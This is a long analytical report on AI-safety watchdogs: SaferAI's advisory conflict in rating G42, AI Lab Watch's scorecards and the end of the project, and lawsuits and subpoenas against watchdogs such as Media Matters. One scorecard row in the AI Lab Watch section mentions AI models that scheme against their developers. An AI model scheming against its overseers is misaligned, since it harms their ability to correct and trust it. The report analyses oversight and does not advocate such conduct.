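Other descriptions suggest that SaferAI had a smaller role. G42 writes on its website that it built the framework in collaboration with SaferAI and METR. In a press release, it credits both with insights that helped shape its governance and risk mitigation strategies. Stelling and colleagues state in a footnote that SaferAI contributed to the process of writing the framework.

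It is unclear from these accounts whether G42 paid SaferAI. SaferAI may have charged a fee or worked for free to get a good example published. Even without a fee, it had a reason to want the framework to score well, since a low grade would have reflected badly on its own advice.

SaferAI then ranked G42 third of the twelve companies, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. G42 was within three points of the median in three of the scoring groups. Its governance score was almost twice the median, and without that group it would have ranked fifth. G42 said in its press release that SaferAI had helped it with governance.

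G42 could easily have stood out without favouritism. It promised in writing to have a governance board, internal audits, annual external reviews and a public transparency report, while seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. SaferAI also knew what a framework should contain to satisfy its own criteria, and would be expected to tell a client.

Slightly generous scoring would not explain G42's rank. For G42 to fall level with Meta, its governance score would have had to drop 12 points, from 38 to 26 percent. That would take something like cutting scores from 50 to 25 percent on criteria that carry half the group's weight. Readers who suspect the scoring was that generous can check the published quotations.

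The bigger problem is that a company could earn the same score by being careful or by getting expert help with a document. The external reviews that G42 promised could show whether it follows its framework, if someone other than SaferAI does them.

SaferAI disclosed its role in two footnotes to the paper. But the method has no rule for scoring a company that SaferAI has advised, and it is unclear whether the people who worked on G42's framework stayed out of the scoring. SaferAI also does not appear to publish a general conflict-of-interest policy. By contrast, GovAI, a research organization in the same field, links to its policy from blog posts such as *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund.

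The footnotes cover only G42. BlueDot Impact lists both advising "leading AI companies" on their frameworks and publishing the ratings under one area of SaferAI's work. TRENDS Group's profile of Malcolm Murray, SaferAI's head of research, also says he gives strategic direction to AI developers. Murray is the corresponding author of the ratings paper. Readers can be cautious about G42's score, but because SaferAI has no public client list, they don't know whether it also advised any of the other eleven companies.

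### The comparison with credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Since the 1970s, borrowers have usually paid for these ratings, so an agency that gives a low grade risks losing a customer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top grades to many mortgage-backed securities that later failed. Banks had often designed the securities around the agencies' models and discussed with analysts what would earn the best grade.

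SaferAI, by contrast, chooses whom to rate, and a developer can't withhold a bad result or switch to a more lenient rater. Many investors are allowed to buy only highly rated debt, whereas a developer with a low SaferAI score can still raise money and sell its models. There is also no sign of general grade inflation, since no company has scored above 35 percent under the current method.

The comparison with credit-rating agencies fits SaferAI's advice to G42 better than it fits the payment. EU rules from 2009 bar a credit-rating agency from advising a company it rates on its legal structure, assets or activities. US regulators bar an agency from rating a security if the agency recommended how to structure it. If the same principle applied to safety frameworks, SaferAI could not have both co-written G42's framework and scored it, even if it had worked for free. It could have followed the principle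 by leaving G42 out of the ranking.

Those rules would heavily burden a field with so few experts. G42 might have written a worse framework without SaferAI and METR, and few other organizations could have helped. But SaferAI would have lost very little by leaving one company unscored.

### How it treated Anthropic's revisions

SaferAI has taken money from Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, and has ranked Anthropic first in every edition of its ratings. If SaferAI were protecting his investment, it would probably have been lenient when Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy.

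Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates its version 2.0 to October 15, 2024, about two weeks after SaferAI's first ratings. Papadatos, then SaferAI's managing director, publicly criticized the revision for replacing precise limits with vague descriptions. The first version had defined one threshold as a 50 percent success rate on a set of autonomy tasks. The new one referred to a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up AI progress. An online commenter agreed that the new threshold was much higher, but replied that the old policy had never been as precise as Papadatos claimed. So his criticism may have been too harsh, whereas a worried investor would have wanted it to be milder.

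In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring protection against insiders under ASL-3, its security standard for more dangerous models. According to Campos, it did so ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said its view of the risk had changed. Campos thought this might be part of the reason, but suspected that the company had also found the original standard too hard to meet in time. He thought it was better to change a commitment than to break it, but he disliked Anthropic's explanation. In the same talk, he called Anthropic's policy the best overall but complained that it allowed temporary safeguards where the company should stop.

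The February 2026 revision, version 3.0, is a harder case. Williams and Freund call it the most significant update to the policy so far. Earlier versions tied specific safeguards to levels of capability and included a commitment to pause development. SaferAI's benchmark calls for a commitment to pause, so the new policy might score quite differently. Anthropic had published four more versions by July, but SaferAI's score of 34 percent still refers to version 2.2 from May 2025.

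If the new policy is weaker, the delay has helped Anthropic. It may have helped others too, since SaferAI has not scored the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May 2026. The delay is more likely due to a slow schedule than to favouritism, particularly because SaferAI is a small organization that has to produce and explain 780 scores each time.

The scores show little sign of favouritism either. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point, and OpenAI scored higher in two of the four groups. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic a clearer lead, placing it first in five of six areas. But Tallinn co-founded the institute, which makes its agreement with SaferAI's ranking less reassuring.

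### Google DeepMind's objection

Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta in the first edition but fell behind Meta in July 2025. According to Semafor, Google DeepMind objected that the report did not account for all of the company's safety efforts.

DeepMind's objection is accurate, but SaferAI made that choice deliberately. Stelling and colleagues write that Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models. DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They also point out that AI Lab Watch, which considered a wider range of evidence, gave DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. The objection is a good reason not to read SaferAI's score as a measure of a company's safety, but it doesn't show that SaferAI misjudged the framework.

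Meta's rise is also evidence against political bias. Campos considers the EU's AI code of practice a major success, and he noted in his August 2025 talk that DeepMind had signed it and Meta had not. SaferAI still ranked Meta higher, partly because Meta described concrete scenarios in which its models could cause a catastrophe.

### Legal exposure in France

SaferAI is not known to have received any of OpenAI's 2025 subpoenas. The simplest explanation is its lack of a prominent role in the dispute over OpenAI's restructuring.

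SaferAI's location in France would have made a subpoena harder to enforce. A US court usually has no direct power over a French organization that is not a party to the case and has no US office. OpenAI would normally have had to use the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty on gathering evidence abroad. France expects such requests to list specific documents and show a direct link to the dispute, so a demand for all communications about OpenAI's governance would probably have failed. A 1968 French law also makes it an offence to supply business information for a foreign lawsuit outside the treaty channels.

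French law gives less protection in other respects. Defamation can be a criminal offence, and the publisher generally has to prove that a damaging statement was true or made in good faith. SaferAI prints the passage on which it bases each score, which would help it prove either.

### What the EU work adds

In February 2026 SaferAI gained a source of income that doesn't depend on AI investors. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office chose SaferAI, SecureBio and the research nonprofit FAR.AI, which leads the group, for a three-year study of whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

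The whole tender was worth €9 million across six contracts, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). This contract had a budget of about €1.8 million. SaferAI's share is not public, but an equal three-way split before paying subcontractors would give it €600,000, or €200,000 a year. That annual amount would be similar to the unconditional part of its 2025 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but would last three years. However, the contract pays for work on weapons risks, so SaferAI would still need other money for the ratings.

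The standards work probably brings in little money, because standards bodies don't usually pay the experts who draft their texts, but it gives SaferAI influence. BlueDot Impact says SaferAI has a leading role in EN 18228, a European standard, and ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international one. Companies can use European standards to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, so a sentence SaferAI gets into one may affect more developers than giving a company a low grade would.

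Campos says the EU code built on and largely improved SaferAI's own risk management framework. SaferAI's influence on the code had limits, since independent experts ran the drafting and developers could give their views at more than ten workshops. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble some of the code's provisions, so a developer could hire SaferAI for help with European rules and raise its rating at the same time, without asking for any favour.

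Undisclosed clients matter more under the contract because the consortium will assess advanced AI models for the AI Office. EU procurement rules allow the Commission to reject bidders whose other interests could compromise their work, so the Commission may know which developers SaferAI advises, even though readers of the ratings do not.

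## AI Lab Watch, a watchdog run by one person

Zach Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025, while OpenAI was subpoenaing other critics. He is not known to have received a subpoena. The Midas Project and Encode both received subpoenas and kept working, so legal pressure is a poor explanation for why his project ended.

### The first scorecard

Stein-Perlman launched the site on April 30, 2024. He listed actions that AI companies could take to reduce extreme risks and graded each company on whether it took them. The categories of actions included deployment, risk assessment, security, internal governance and alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend.

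A critic from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, quickly objected to the scorecard. By his reading, 30 percent of the internal governance score came from whistleblower policies and 20 percent from not using agreements that stop former staff from criticizing the company. A company could therefore earn half the points with those two policies and would get none for having a chief risk officer or an audit committee. He also thought the scorecard gave too much credit for promises that companies could easily break. He doubted the security scores because the big technology companies had far more experience protecting valuable data than Anthropic or OpenAI.

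Another reader noticed that a company could lose points for publishing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, even after carefully assessing the risk. Stein-Perlman agreed this was a flaw. He had asked friends for advice before the launch, but he had no colleague whose job was to check his scoring.

One supporter hoped the site's list of each company's actions would also give people worried about AI a better basis for comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. Critics often accused these people of favouring Anthropic because they had friends there. He thought the accusation had some merit, since many of them could not explain exactly how the two companies differed.

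### The scorecard he rebuilt in 2025

On May 26, 2025, Stein-Perlman replaced the scorecard with a new one that he had written from scratch. An unofficial copy of Stein-Perlman's site shows how seven companies scored in five of its categories:

| What companies should do | Highest score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 44% | 6% |
| Prepare for models that scheme against their developers | 8% | 2% |
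| Publish safety research and help outside researchers | 70% | 25% |
| Prevent catastrophic misuse | 14% | 1% |
| Protect model weights and code from the most capable attackers | 5% | 0% |

The earlier argument about security mattered less under this standard, since even the best company was close to zero.

Stein-Perlman weighted each criterion by its current importance for safety and by how much it revealed about a company. He called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and said he endorsed the words more than the numbers. In the comments on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why there were so many numbers if Stein-Perlman doubted them. Stein-Perlman answered that they conveyed a lot of real information and that he knew of no better design. Oliver Habryka, who had worked on the design, said the numbers helped readers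 find the interesting parts, such as a category in which the companies differed widely. Another reader asked what a score of 37 percent meant but got no answer.

That reader had a point. The gap between scores of 44 and 6 percent probably reflects a real difference, but the gap between 8 and 4 percent could easily come from one person's choice of weights.

Stein-Perlman launched a companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, on the same day. It examined the companies' own risk assessments, and he described it as mostly a reference for AI safety professionals.

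### Test results that did not support the claims

Before releasing a powerful model, a developer usually tests whether it could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. It then publishes a report with the results and a conclusion about whether the model is safe to release. In June 2025, Stein-Perlman concluded in *AI Lab Watch* that these reports mostly did not support the companies' claims.

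His main complaint was that companies rarely explained why their results meant a model was safe. For example, a developer might find that its model solves laboratory problems as well as a trained biologist, yet say it would give a beginner little help with a weapon. That result doesn't support the conclusion and may even count against it. To justify its claim, the developer would have to say what score would have worried it and why a beginner could not use expert-level advice. It would also have to show that it had tried hard to get the model's best performance, because a half-hearted test makes any model look safe.

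A developer has good reason to withhold the questions and answers from detailed biological tests, since they could help an attacker. But that risk rarely prevents a company from stating its threshold.

Reletter's index page for his newsletter, *AI Lab Watch*, includes the opening of an August 2025 issue. In it, he wrote that a company can argue a model is safe by showing either that it lacks dangerous capabilities or that it is safe despite having them. Companies had relied on the first argument until about three months earlier, he wrote, but some were now saying that their safeguards kept people safe.

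This made the safeguards much more important, and he had given them low marks. In another issue that summer, he wrote that companies planned only security level three or four out of five for powerful models. He thought this was very inadequate and that the companies would probably not follow even these plans.

### The criticism of Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in the company who can elect some of its directors. The trust is supposed to help Anthropic put its public mission ahead of profit when the two conflict.

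In May 2024 Stein-Perlman published "Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless". He argued that a large enough majority of stockholders could apparently overrule or change the trust, and that Anthropic should publish the details. If stockholders have that power, the trust can protect Anthropic's mission only when they don't strongly object.

There is a reasonable case for letting stockholders intervene, since trustees can make serious mistakes and a company may need a way to correct them. A very large majority could also be hard to assemble if the founders held many of the votes. The strength of his criticism therefore depended on the size of the majority and on who could vote. Outsiders did not know enough about either, so he was right to put "maybe" in the title.

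Two weeks later Stein-Perlman wrote about Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which sets out the rights of its stockholders. He said it contained new details about the trust but left most questions open. According to *AI Lab Watch*, an entry in an index of the blog Astral Codex Ten, the argument reached a wider audience through that blog in 2025.

He also criticized Anthropic's competitors, calling Google DeepMind's first safety framework "weak and unambitious", OpenAI's revised one "totally inadequate" and xAI's "dreadful". His work covered the companies more evenly than the Midas Project's did, which makes it harder to argue that he was helping one of them against the others.

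### Income and personal ties

When AI Lab Watch launched, it had no funding and took up most of Stein-Perlman's time. It is unclear what he lived on. He said the project had no affiliation with any person or organization. The newsletter was free.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $371,000 for him in 2025, which would have lasted almost two and a half years if his salary and other costs came to $150,000 a year. It is unclear whether he accepted the grant or what happened to it when he stopped. The fund recommended the money despite Tallinn's stake in Anthropic and the recipient's criticism of the company's trust.

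Stein-Perlman's known ties to the industry were social. Around the end of 2024, he wrote that he was socially close to Redwood Research, METR and the Alignment Research Center, another safety research group. He also had at least one contact inside Anthropic, whom he cited as "an Anthropic human" when he wrote about the founders' 80 percent pledge, which was then hard to find online. In July 2024, he offered safety consultations to people who worked at AI companies.

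Contacts like these help a watchdog learn things that companies don't publish, but they can also make criticism socially awkward. Stein-Perlman still criticized Anthropic. He does not appear to have said publicly whether he owned shares in any AI company. One reader had thought that he and Hatfield-Dodds were the same person. After learning that Stein-Perlman did not work at Anthropic, the reader said it made more sense that he ran a site comparing AI companies.

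### The newsletter did not fade out

The newsletter had 20 issues. The dates of 17 are known or can be narrowed down, and the other three probably came out in the first weeks.

| Period | Issues |
|---|---|
| April to June 2024 | 3, and probably 3 more |
| July to December 2024 | 6 |
| January to June 2025 | 3 or 4 |
| July to September 2025 | 4 or 5 |
| October 2025 to mid-2026 | None |

His longest break between issues lasted from early November 2024 to mid-April 2025, when he may have been working on the new scorecard. He then published more often than before. The last issue, in September 2025, covered the companies' lobbying and said that all the leading US developers opposed strong regulation to varying degrees.

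The May 2025 scorecard was the last full revision. He may have made smaller changes over the summer.

### Why he may have stopped

Stein-Perlman's notice gives no reason, and he does not seem to have given one elsewhere. His later work offers some clues.

He may have ended the project for lack of money, since he had started it without any. But a grantmaker recommended a large sum for it that same year. If he knew the grant was likely, lack of money probably wasn't the reason, though it could still have played a part if he learned of the grant only after making other plans.

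Fatigue is another possible explanation, since every major release brought another long document to read and he had just rebuilt the whole scorecard. The newsletter gives this little support, because his output rose in the last few months. But people sometimes work hardest just before they give up, so the increase doesn't rule out fatigue.

Stein-Perlman may have decided the work had too little effect. At the launch, he said feedback would determine whether he kept spending most of his time on the site or mostly dropped it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where readers vote on posts, his launch announcement scored 128 points and his post about Anthropic's trust scored 134. His June 2025 post on evaluation reports scored 51, and his August post on safeguards scored 23. But he thought the forum had declined badly around 2024 and that discussion of AI had moved elsewhere,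 so the lower scores may reflect a shrinking audience for everyone who posted there. When he criticized xAI's framework in September 2025, he noted that the company had not replied.

The best-documented change is his shift from writing about AI companies to working on donations. He published his last forum post about AI companies on August 27, 2025, and his first about political donations on October 20. In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, Stein-Perlman (2026) mentions working with a team on donation advice and on which projects deserve money. (LARPing is live-action role-playing, a joke about his inexperience as a grantmaker.) *SHUT UP AND MULTIPLY*, which appears to introduce the same series of posts, describes an early focus on US politics and a later focus on very large projects, such as buying computing power if AI progress suddenly accelerates.

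His advice to grantmakers suggests how he might have thought about his own time. If a grantmaker can always find projects that do a dollar's worth of good per dollar, moving $1 million to a project that does ten times as much good adds $9 million in value. Moving it to one that does one and a half times as much adds only $500,000. He concluded that people should put most of their effort into finding exceptional opportunities, and should compare different kinds of work before choosing among similar projects. Someone who believes this would leave a useful scorecard for work he thought was several times more valuable.

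Stein-Perlman also seems to have ranked watchdogs below some other causes. In a note on where to donate, apparently from late 2025, he recommended the Midas Project, METR and a few other nonprofits. But he said that he and some friends had private recommendations about four times as good, and that his favourite was the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor. Supporting Bores was another way to try to hold developers to safety rules.

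All of this came after he had stopped. He may have left because he had found something better to do, or left for another reason and then formed these views in his new job.

### What disappeared with him

When Stein-Perlman launched the project, he asked for collaborators and said he was interested in finding it an institutional home. Michael Keenan did most of the web development in 2024, and Lightcone, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, designed the 2025 version of the site. But Stein-Perlman still chose the criteria, read the companies' documents and assigned the scores.

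When Stein-Perlman's attention moved elsewhere, nobody had the job of replacing him. An employer could have advertised his position. SaferAI survived a change of leader because it had a staff and a board. The Midas Project also began with one full-time employee, but it was an organization that could raise money and hire more people.

Working alone also exposed him to more legal risk. He never incorporated the project, so anyone who sued over its findings would probably have sued him personally, and he would have had to stop monitoring to deal with the case. No such lawsuit is known.

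He stopped the month California's governor signed SB 53, a few months before safety frameworks became legally binding there. His scorecard therefore doesn't cover the framework OpenAI published under the law or Anthropic's 2026 revision of its own. Readers can still use it as a record of mid-2025, but not to compare the companies today.

No one appears to have taken over either site. The Future of Life Institute still grades companies on their conduct as well as their policies, so its index is the closest substitute for the scorecard. SaferAI rates written frameworks, and the Midas Project looks mainly for broken commitments. Neither does quite what he did in June 2025, when he asked whether the companies' test results justified their conclusions. Those conclusions can be wrong even when a developer publishes every assessment it promised.

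An outsider could easily miss that the work had ended. About nine months after the last issue, Reletter still listed the newsletter as active and published weekly, though it had never come out more than about twice a month. By September 2026, Stein-Perlman's profile on another forum mentioned AI Lab Watch only as a previous project. In his donation advice, he recommended supporting the Midas Project because it needed only a little more money and took none from the industry.

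## What lawsuits did to Media Matters and the Center for Countering Digital Hate

Media Matters for America and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, two nonprofits that monitor social media, have been in court with X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, since 2023. These disputes have lasted for years, while OpenAI seems to have let at least one of its subpoenas lapse within months. Media Matters staff have described the effects of the litigation in sworn statements.

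| Legal action | Started | What judges did | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's suit against the Center | July 2023 | Dismissed it in March 2024 | Appeal argued in September 2026 |
| X's suit against Media Matters | November 2023 | Refused to dismiss it in August 2024 | Still exchanging evidence in July 2026 |
| Texas attorney general's demand to Media Matters | November 2023 | Blocked it in 2024 | Appeals court upheld the block in 2025 |
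| Missouri attorney general's demand to Media Matters | Within months of the Texas demand | Blocked it in 2024 | Missouri gave it up |
| Federal Trade Commission's demand to Media Matters | May 2025 | Blocked it in August 2025 | Settled in May 2026 |

### X's suit against Media Matters

On November 16, 2023, Media Matters reported that companies' advertisements were appearing on X next to antisemitic posts, and that Musk had endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and four days after the report, X sued Media Matters and the reporter in a federal court in Texas. The claims included business disparagement (harming a company with false statements about its business) and tortious interference (wrongly damaging its dealings with others, in this case advertisers), according to Law & Crime's *'Sufficient allegations'*.

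X mainly objects to how Media Matters got its screenshots. According to JNS's *Judge orders X to share deleted antisemitic posts with Media Matters*, X accuses the group of "knowingly and maliciously" manufacturing the pairings of advertisements and extremist posts, then presenting them as what ordinary users see. If X is right, the report could have been misleading even though each advertisement did appear beside the post, but no court has decided whether the report was misleading.

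Media Matters argued that the case did not belong in Texas, since it had written the report in Maryland and published it in Washington, and X was then based in California. Judge Reed O'Connor disagreed in August 2024, reasoning that Media Matters had targeted companies headquartered in his district, such as AT&T, and so had "fair warning" that it might be sued there (Fortune, 2024). In July 2025 a federal appeals court found that he had not properly analysed a request to move the case to California and told him to reconsider it (Bloomberg Law, *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters' Texas to California Bid*, 2025). The case was still in his court a year later.

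The trial has been delayed repeatedly. The court first planned it for April 2025, and a docket on PacerMonitor shows a later date of February 23, 2026, which also passed without a trial. In April 2026 O'Connor ordered Media Matters to give X its employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*). In July he ordered X to produce by the end of August the posts it had deleted from the extremist accounts, along with related internal messages.

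X's subsidiaries also sued Media Matters in other countries. In April 2025 a federal judge in California thought it "almost certain" that X had filed so many suits mainly to "bully Media Matters and inflict financial hardship upon it" rather than to defend its rights.

Robertson, in *Judge who owns Tesla stock greenlights X lawsuit against critics*, reported in August 2024 that Musk's legal campaign had already caused layoffs at Media Matters, nine months after X sued and long before any jury could hear the case. Techdirt's *Elon Musk's Ridiculous SLAPP Suit Gets Green Light from Partisan Judge* (2024) goes too far in arguing that Musk had in effect won as soon as O'Connor let the case continue, because X could still lose and the report could be ruled fair. But a later victory for Media Matters would not by itself bring back the people it had laid off.

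### The Federal Trade Commission's demand

In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand, an agency's version of a subpoena. The sixteen-page demand covered twenty categories of information going back to January 2019. The FTC asked for the group's budgets, its methods for evaluating news sources, and everything it had handed over or received in its litigation with X over advertiser boycotts. It also asked for all documents about thirteen other organizations that track or rate websites for problems such as misinformation.

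Media Matters asked the FTC to withdraw the demand, but the agency's chairman, Ferguson, refused in July in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. He explained that the FTC was investigating whether advertisers and their agencies had illegally agreed to use shared lists of "unsuitable" publishers to decide where to advertise. It had sent seventeen such demands, including some to ad agencies and trade associations. He compared the FTC's powers to those of a grand jury and said Media Matters had not shown that it had gathered the material for news reporting rather than advocacy.

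This was a plausible subject for an investigation, since an agreement among competing companies to boycott a publisher can break antitrust law. Media Matters replied in court that its reporting was not a boycott. Its *Plaintiff's Memorandum in Support of Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) also argues that the FTC has no authority to enforce antitrust law against a nonprofit.

### Whether the demand was retaliation

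Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the FTC's demand on August 15, 2025. She found that the agency had probably issued it to punish Media Matters for its article about X (Wiggin and Dana, *D.C. District Court Blocks FTC Investigation Into Watchdog Journalism Non-Profit*, 2025; court records). The FTC asked the federal appeals court in Washington to suspend her order, but two of the three judges refused in October (*Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, D.C. Circuit, 2025).

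To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a speaker has to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech caused the response. The FTC contested only causation.

The majority relied on circumstantial evidence. Media Matters had faced lawsuits and official demands almost continuously since its article, and courts had already blocked similar demands from Texas and Missouri as likely retaliation. The FTC's demand was very broad and omitted the legally required explanation of what conduct the agency was investigating. Before becoming chairman, Ferguson had said the FTC should investigate because "progressives" who were "fighting disinformation" would not give up. He then hired three people who had publicly attacked Media Matters, including one who had called it "scum of the earth".

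Judge Justin Walker dissented. He pointed out that the article did not mention the FTC and was a year and a half old when the investigation began. He also noted that no FTC decision-maker had said anything about Media Matters beforehand, and that sixteen other organizations had received demands too. The last point is his strongest because it suggests the FTC might have sent Media Matters a demand anyway. The majority answered that the FTC had not shown that the other demands were as broad.

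The ruling was also preliminary. The majority stressed that the facts were unusual and that Media Matters would still have to prove the motive and overcome the presumption that agencies act properly.

The FTC withdrew its demand for Media Matters' documents on April 16, 2026, after the appeals court had heard oral argument, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. The FTC said it no longer needed the documents because it had reached a settlement with three advertising agencies, according to MLex's *US FTC moves to voluntarily dismiss appeal in Media Matters suit* (2026). Media Matters (2026) said the agency was trying to avoid losing the appeal, and both explanations may be true.

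Under the settlement announced on May 4, the FTC promised not to send Media Matters a substantially similar demand. The FTC also stated in writing that Media Matters was not the target of any investigation, according to Carusone's *Fight, Don't Fold*. Mondaq's *FTC Settles With Watchdog Journalism Non-Profit Media Matters for America* reports that each side had to pay its own costs. Media Matters therefore got everything it had asked for except reimbursement of its costs.

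The dispute may still make it easier for other groups to challenge such demands early. Agencies often argue that recipients can't challenge a demand in court until the agency tries to enforce it. Just before the settlement, the US Supreme Court ruled for an anti-abortion pregnancy center that was fighting a state subpoena. *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* (Dreid, 2026) reports that Media Matters thought the decision supported its right to sue before enforcement.

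### The work that Media Matters gave up

Three people at Media Matters gave the court sworn statements about the effects of the FTC's demand. One of them, Benjamin Dimiero, said the group had decided not to report on the FTC's conditional approval of a merger between two advertising companies, Omnicom and IPG. Media Matters thought the conditions placed unprecedented limits on the companies' speech. The group had also added checks to its editing of any article that mentioned the FTC or its commissioners.

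This is unusually good evidence of a chilling effect, because Media Matters had obvious expertise on the subject and would have been criticizing the agency that was investigating it.

Julie Millican said some organizations that used to work with Media Matters communicated with it less, others stopped completely, and fewer groups invited it to join their campaigns. Cynthia Padera said Media Matters was having trouble keeping staff and had cut back its research and reporting. The group also said in its complaint that the demand had disrupted its fundraising, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*.

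The earlier demand from Texas had similar effects. Reporters avoided some stories on political extremism, and the group worked less with other journalists.

Media Matters was seeking an injunction when its staff made these statements, so it had reason to describe the damage fully. The statements quoted in the appeals court's order include no figures for how many people left, how many partners withdrew or how much the group lost in donations. But the judge who heard the case believed them, and at that stage the FTC did not deny that the harm was real, arguing instead that Media Matters had brought it on itself. The D.C. Circuit had already rejected a similar argument in the Texas case, finding it reasonable for a group to avoid creating material that it might have to hand over.

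The FTC's share of the damage is harder to determine. X had been suing Media Matters for eighteen months when the FTC's demand arrived, and some staff might have left because of the layoffs. The Omnicom story is easier to attribute to the FTC, since X's lawsuit gave Media Matters no particular reason to avoid writing about an FTC merger decision.

A researcher in another case also described keeping quiet during a lawsuit. In 2023 an activist and the founder of a right-wing website sued the people behind two academic projects on online misinformation, accusing them of censorship. *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (agentsofinfluence, 2026), a newsletter by one of the projects' leaders, says that the judge hearing the suit had attributed an invented quotation to her in a different case. She felt unable to correct him publicly while the suit was before him. He dismissed it in July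 2026, after three years and what she called "an extraordinary amount of time and money".

### How an anti-SLAPP law helped the Center

A SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation", is a suit brought mainly to burden a critic. Many US states have anti-SLAPP laws, which let a court dismiss such suits early and make the plaintiff pay the defendant's legal costs.

Under California's law, the defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech on a public issue or other protected activity, such as petitioning the government. The plaintiff must then show that the claim has some chance of succeeding. If the plaintiff can't, the judge strikes the claim and normally orders the plaintiff to pay the defendant's legal fees. The defendant does not have to prove that the plaintiff meant to silence anyone, which would be difficult at the start of a case.

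X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in California in July 2023. The Center had published several critical reports about the platform, then called Twitter. *Toxic Twitter* estimated that ten accounts Musk had reinstated could bring in up to $19 million a year in advertising. Another report said Twitter had failed to act on 99 of 100 hateful posts by paying subscribers that the Center's researchers had reported.

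X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, accusing it of breaking the site's terms of service by scraping posts (collecting them automatically with software) and of using someone else's login to reach data held by a monitoring company. Because X did not sue for defamation, it did not have to prove that the Center's reports were false. It sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising.

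In *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* (2024), Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the whole case. "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech," he wrote. X had lost money because advertisers reacted to what the Center published, and Breyer did not let it recover that loss by suing over how the Center had collected the posts. He struck the state-law claims under California's anti-SLAPP statute. A state statute can't be used to strike federal claims, so he applied the ordinary rules for dismissal to X's claim under a federal computer access law.

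Breyer reached this decision in less than eight months, while X's suit against Media Matters was still in discovery after more than two and a half years. But X appealed, and the Center was still defending itself three years after the suit began. *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the appeals judges sounded sceptical of X at a hearing on September 30, 2026. One questioned X's claim for damages, and another doubted that the Center could be liable for publishing true information.

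Media Matters could not rely on the same protection. Texas has an anti-SLAPP law too, but the federal appeals court that covers Texas ruled in 2019 that federal courts there can't apply it in cases like X's. Location also mattered when California's governor sued Fox News for defamation in Delaware. In 2026 the judge declined to apply the anti-SLAPP procedures of California or New York (Thomas, 2026, *Newsom Defamation Suit Against Fox News Clears Key Hurdle*). A company that can choose where to sue can therefore sometimes avoid these laws.

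### Why these laws don't stop a subpoena

A defendant can file an anti-SLAPP motion to ask a judge to dismiss a claim. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and the Midas Project without making a claim against either, so there was nothing for a judge to dismiss.

The nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed could not have attacked its counterclaims against Musk either, because they were not parties to the case. Even if they could have, a ruling on the counterclaims would not have decided whether the subpoenas were too broad, since OpenAI could have had a good claim against Musk and still have asked the Midas Project for far too much. A recipient has to object to the subpoena itself, under the rules on relevance, burden and private associations.

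Some anti-SLAPP laws go a little further. The District of Columbia's lets people ask a court to quash a subpoena that would reveal their identity in a dispute over their advocacy. But this protection was designed for anonymous speakers and would not help a named organization protect its emails about a bill.

### What carries over to AI watchdogs

Most of the costs in this section are weak evidence of what OpenAI's subpoenas did, although James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor, has compared the subpoenas with Musk's suits. X wanted damages, so Media Matters and the Center had to defend themselves or risk a large judgment against them. Encode could send a written objection and wait, and OpenAI did not pursue the subpoena. The layoffs at Media Matters therefore show what a long lawsuit can do to a watchdog, but offer little evidence about the effects of a subpoena that the sender drops.

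The FTC's demand is a closer match. It was for documents, including internal discussions and finances, and the FTC never went to court to enforce it. Media Matters still dropped a story, and some of its partners withdrew. So a demand for documents can change a watchdog's work even without a claim for damages or a court order.

The effect on an AI watchdog would probably be smaller than on Media Matters, which faced a demand from the FTC, a government agency that can investigate and sue, on top of several other legal actions. The Midas Project and Encode both kept criticizing OpenAI after their subpoenas, and neither is known to have dropped a story or a bill. Media Matters shows that this kind of self-censorship can happen, but it isn't evidence that either group censored itself.

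The loss of partners may be a better guide to what AI watchdogs could face. An organization that stops emailing Media Matters might just want to keep its messages out of someone else's legal dispute, and it could have the same worry about a group that OpenAI had subpoenaed. The insurers that refused to cover the Midas Project were also outsiders reacting to a legal dispute, though insurers worry about paying claims, not about having their emails read.

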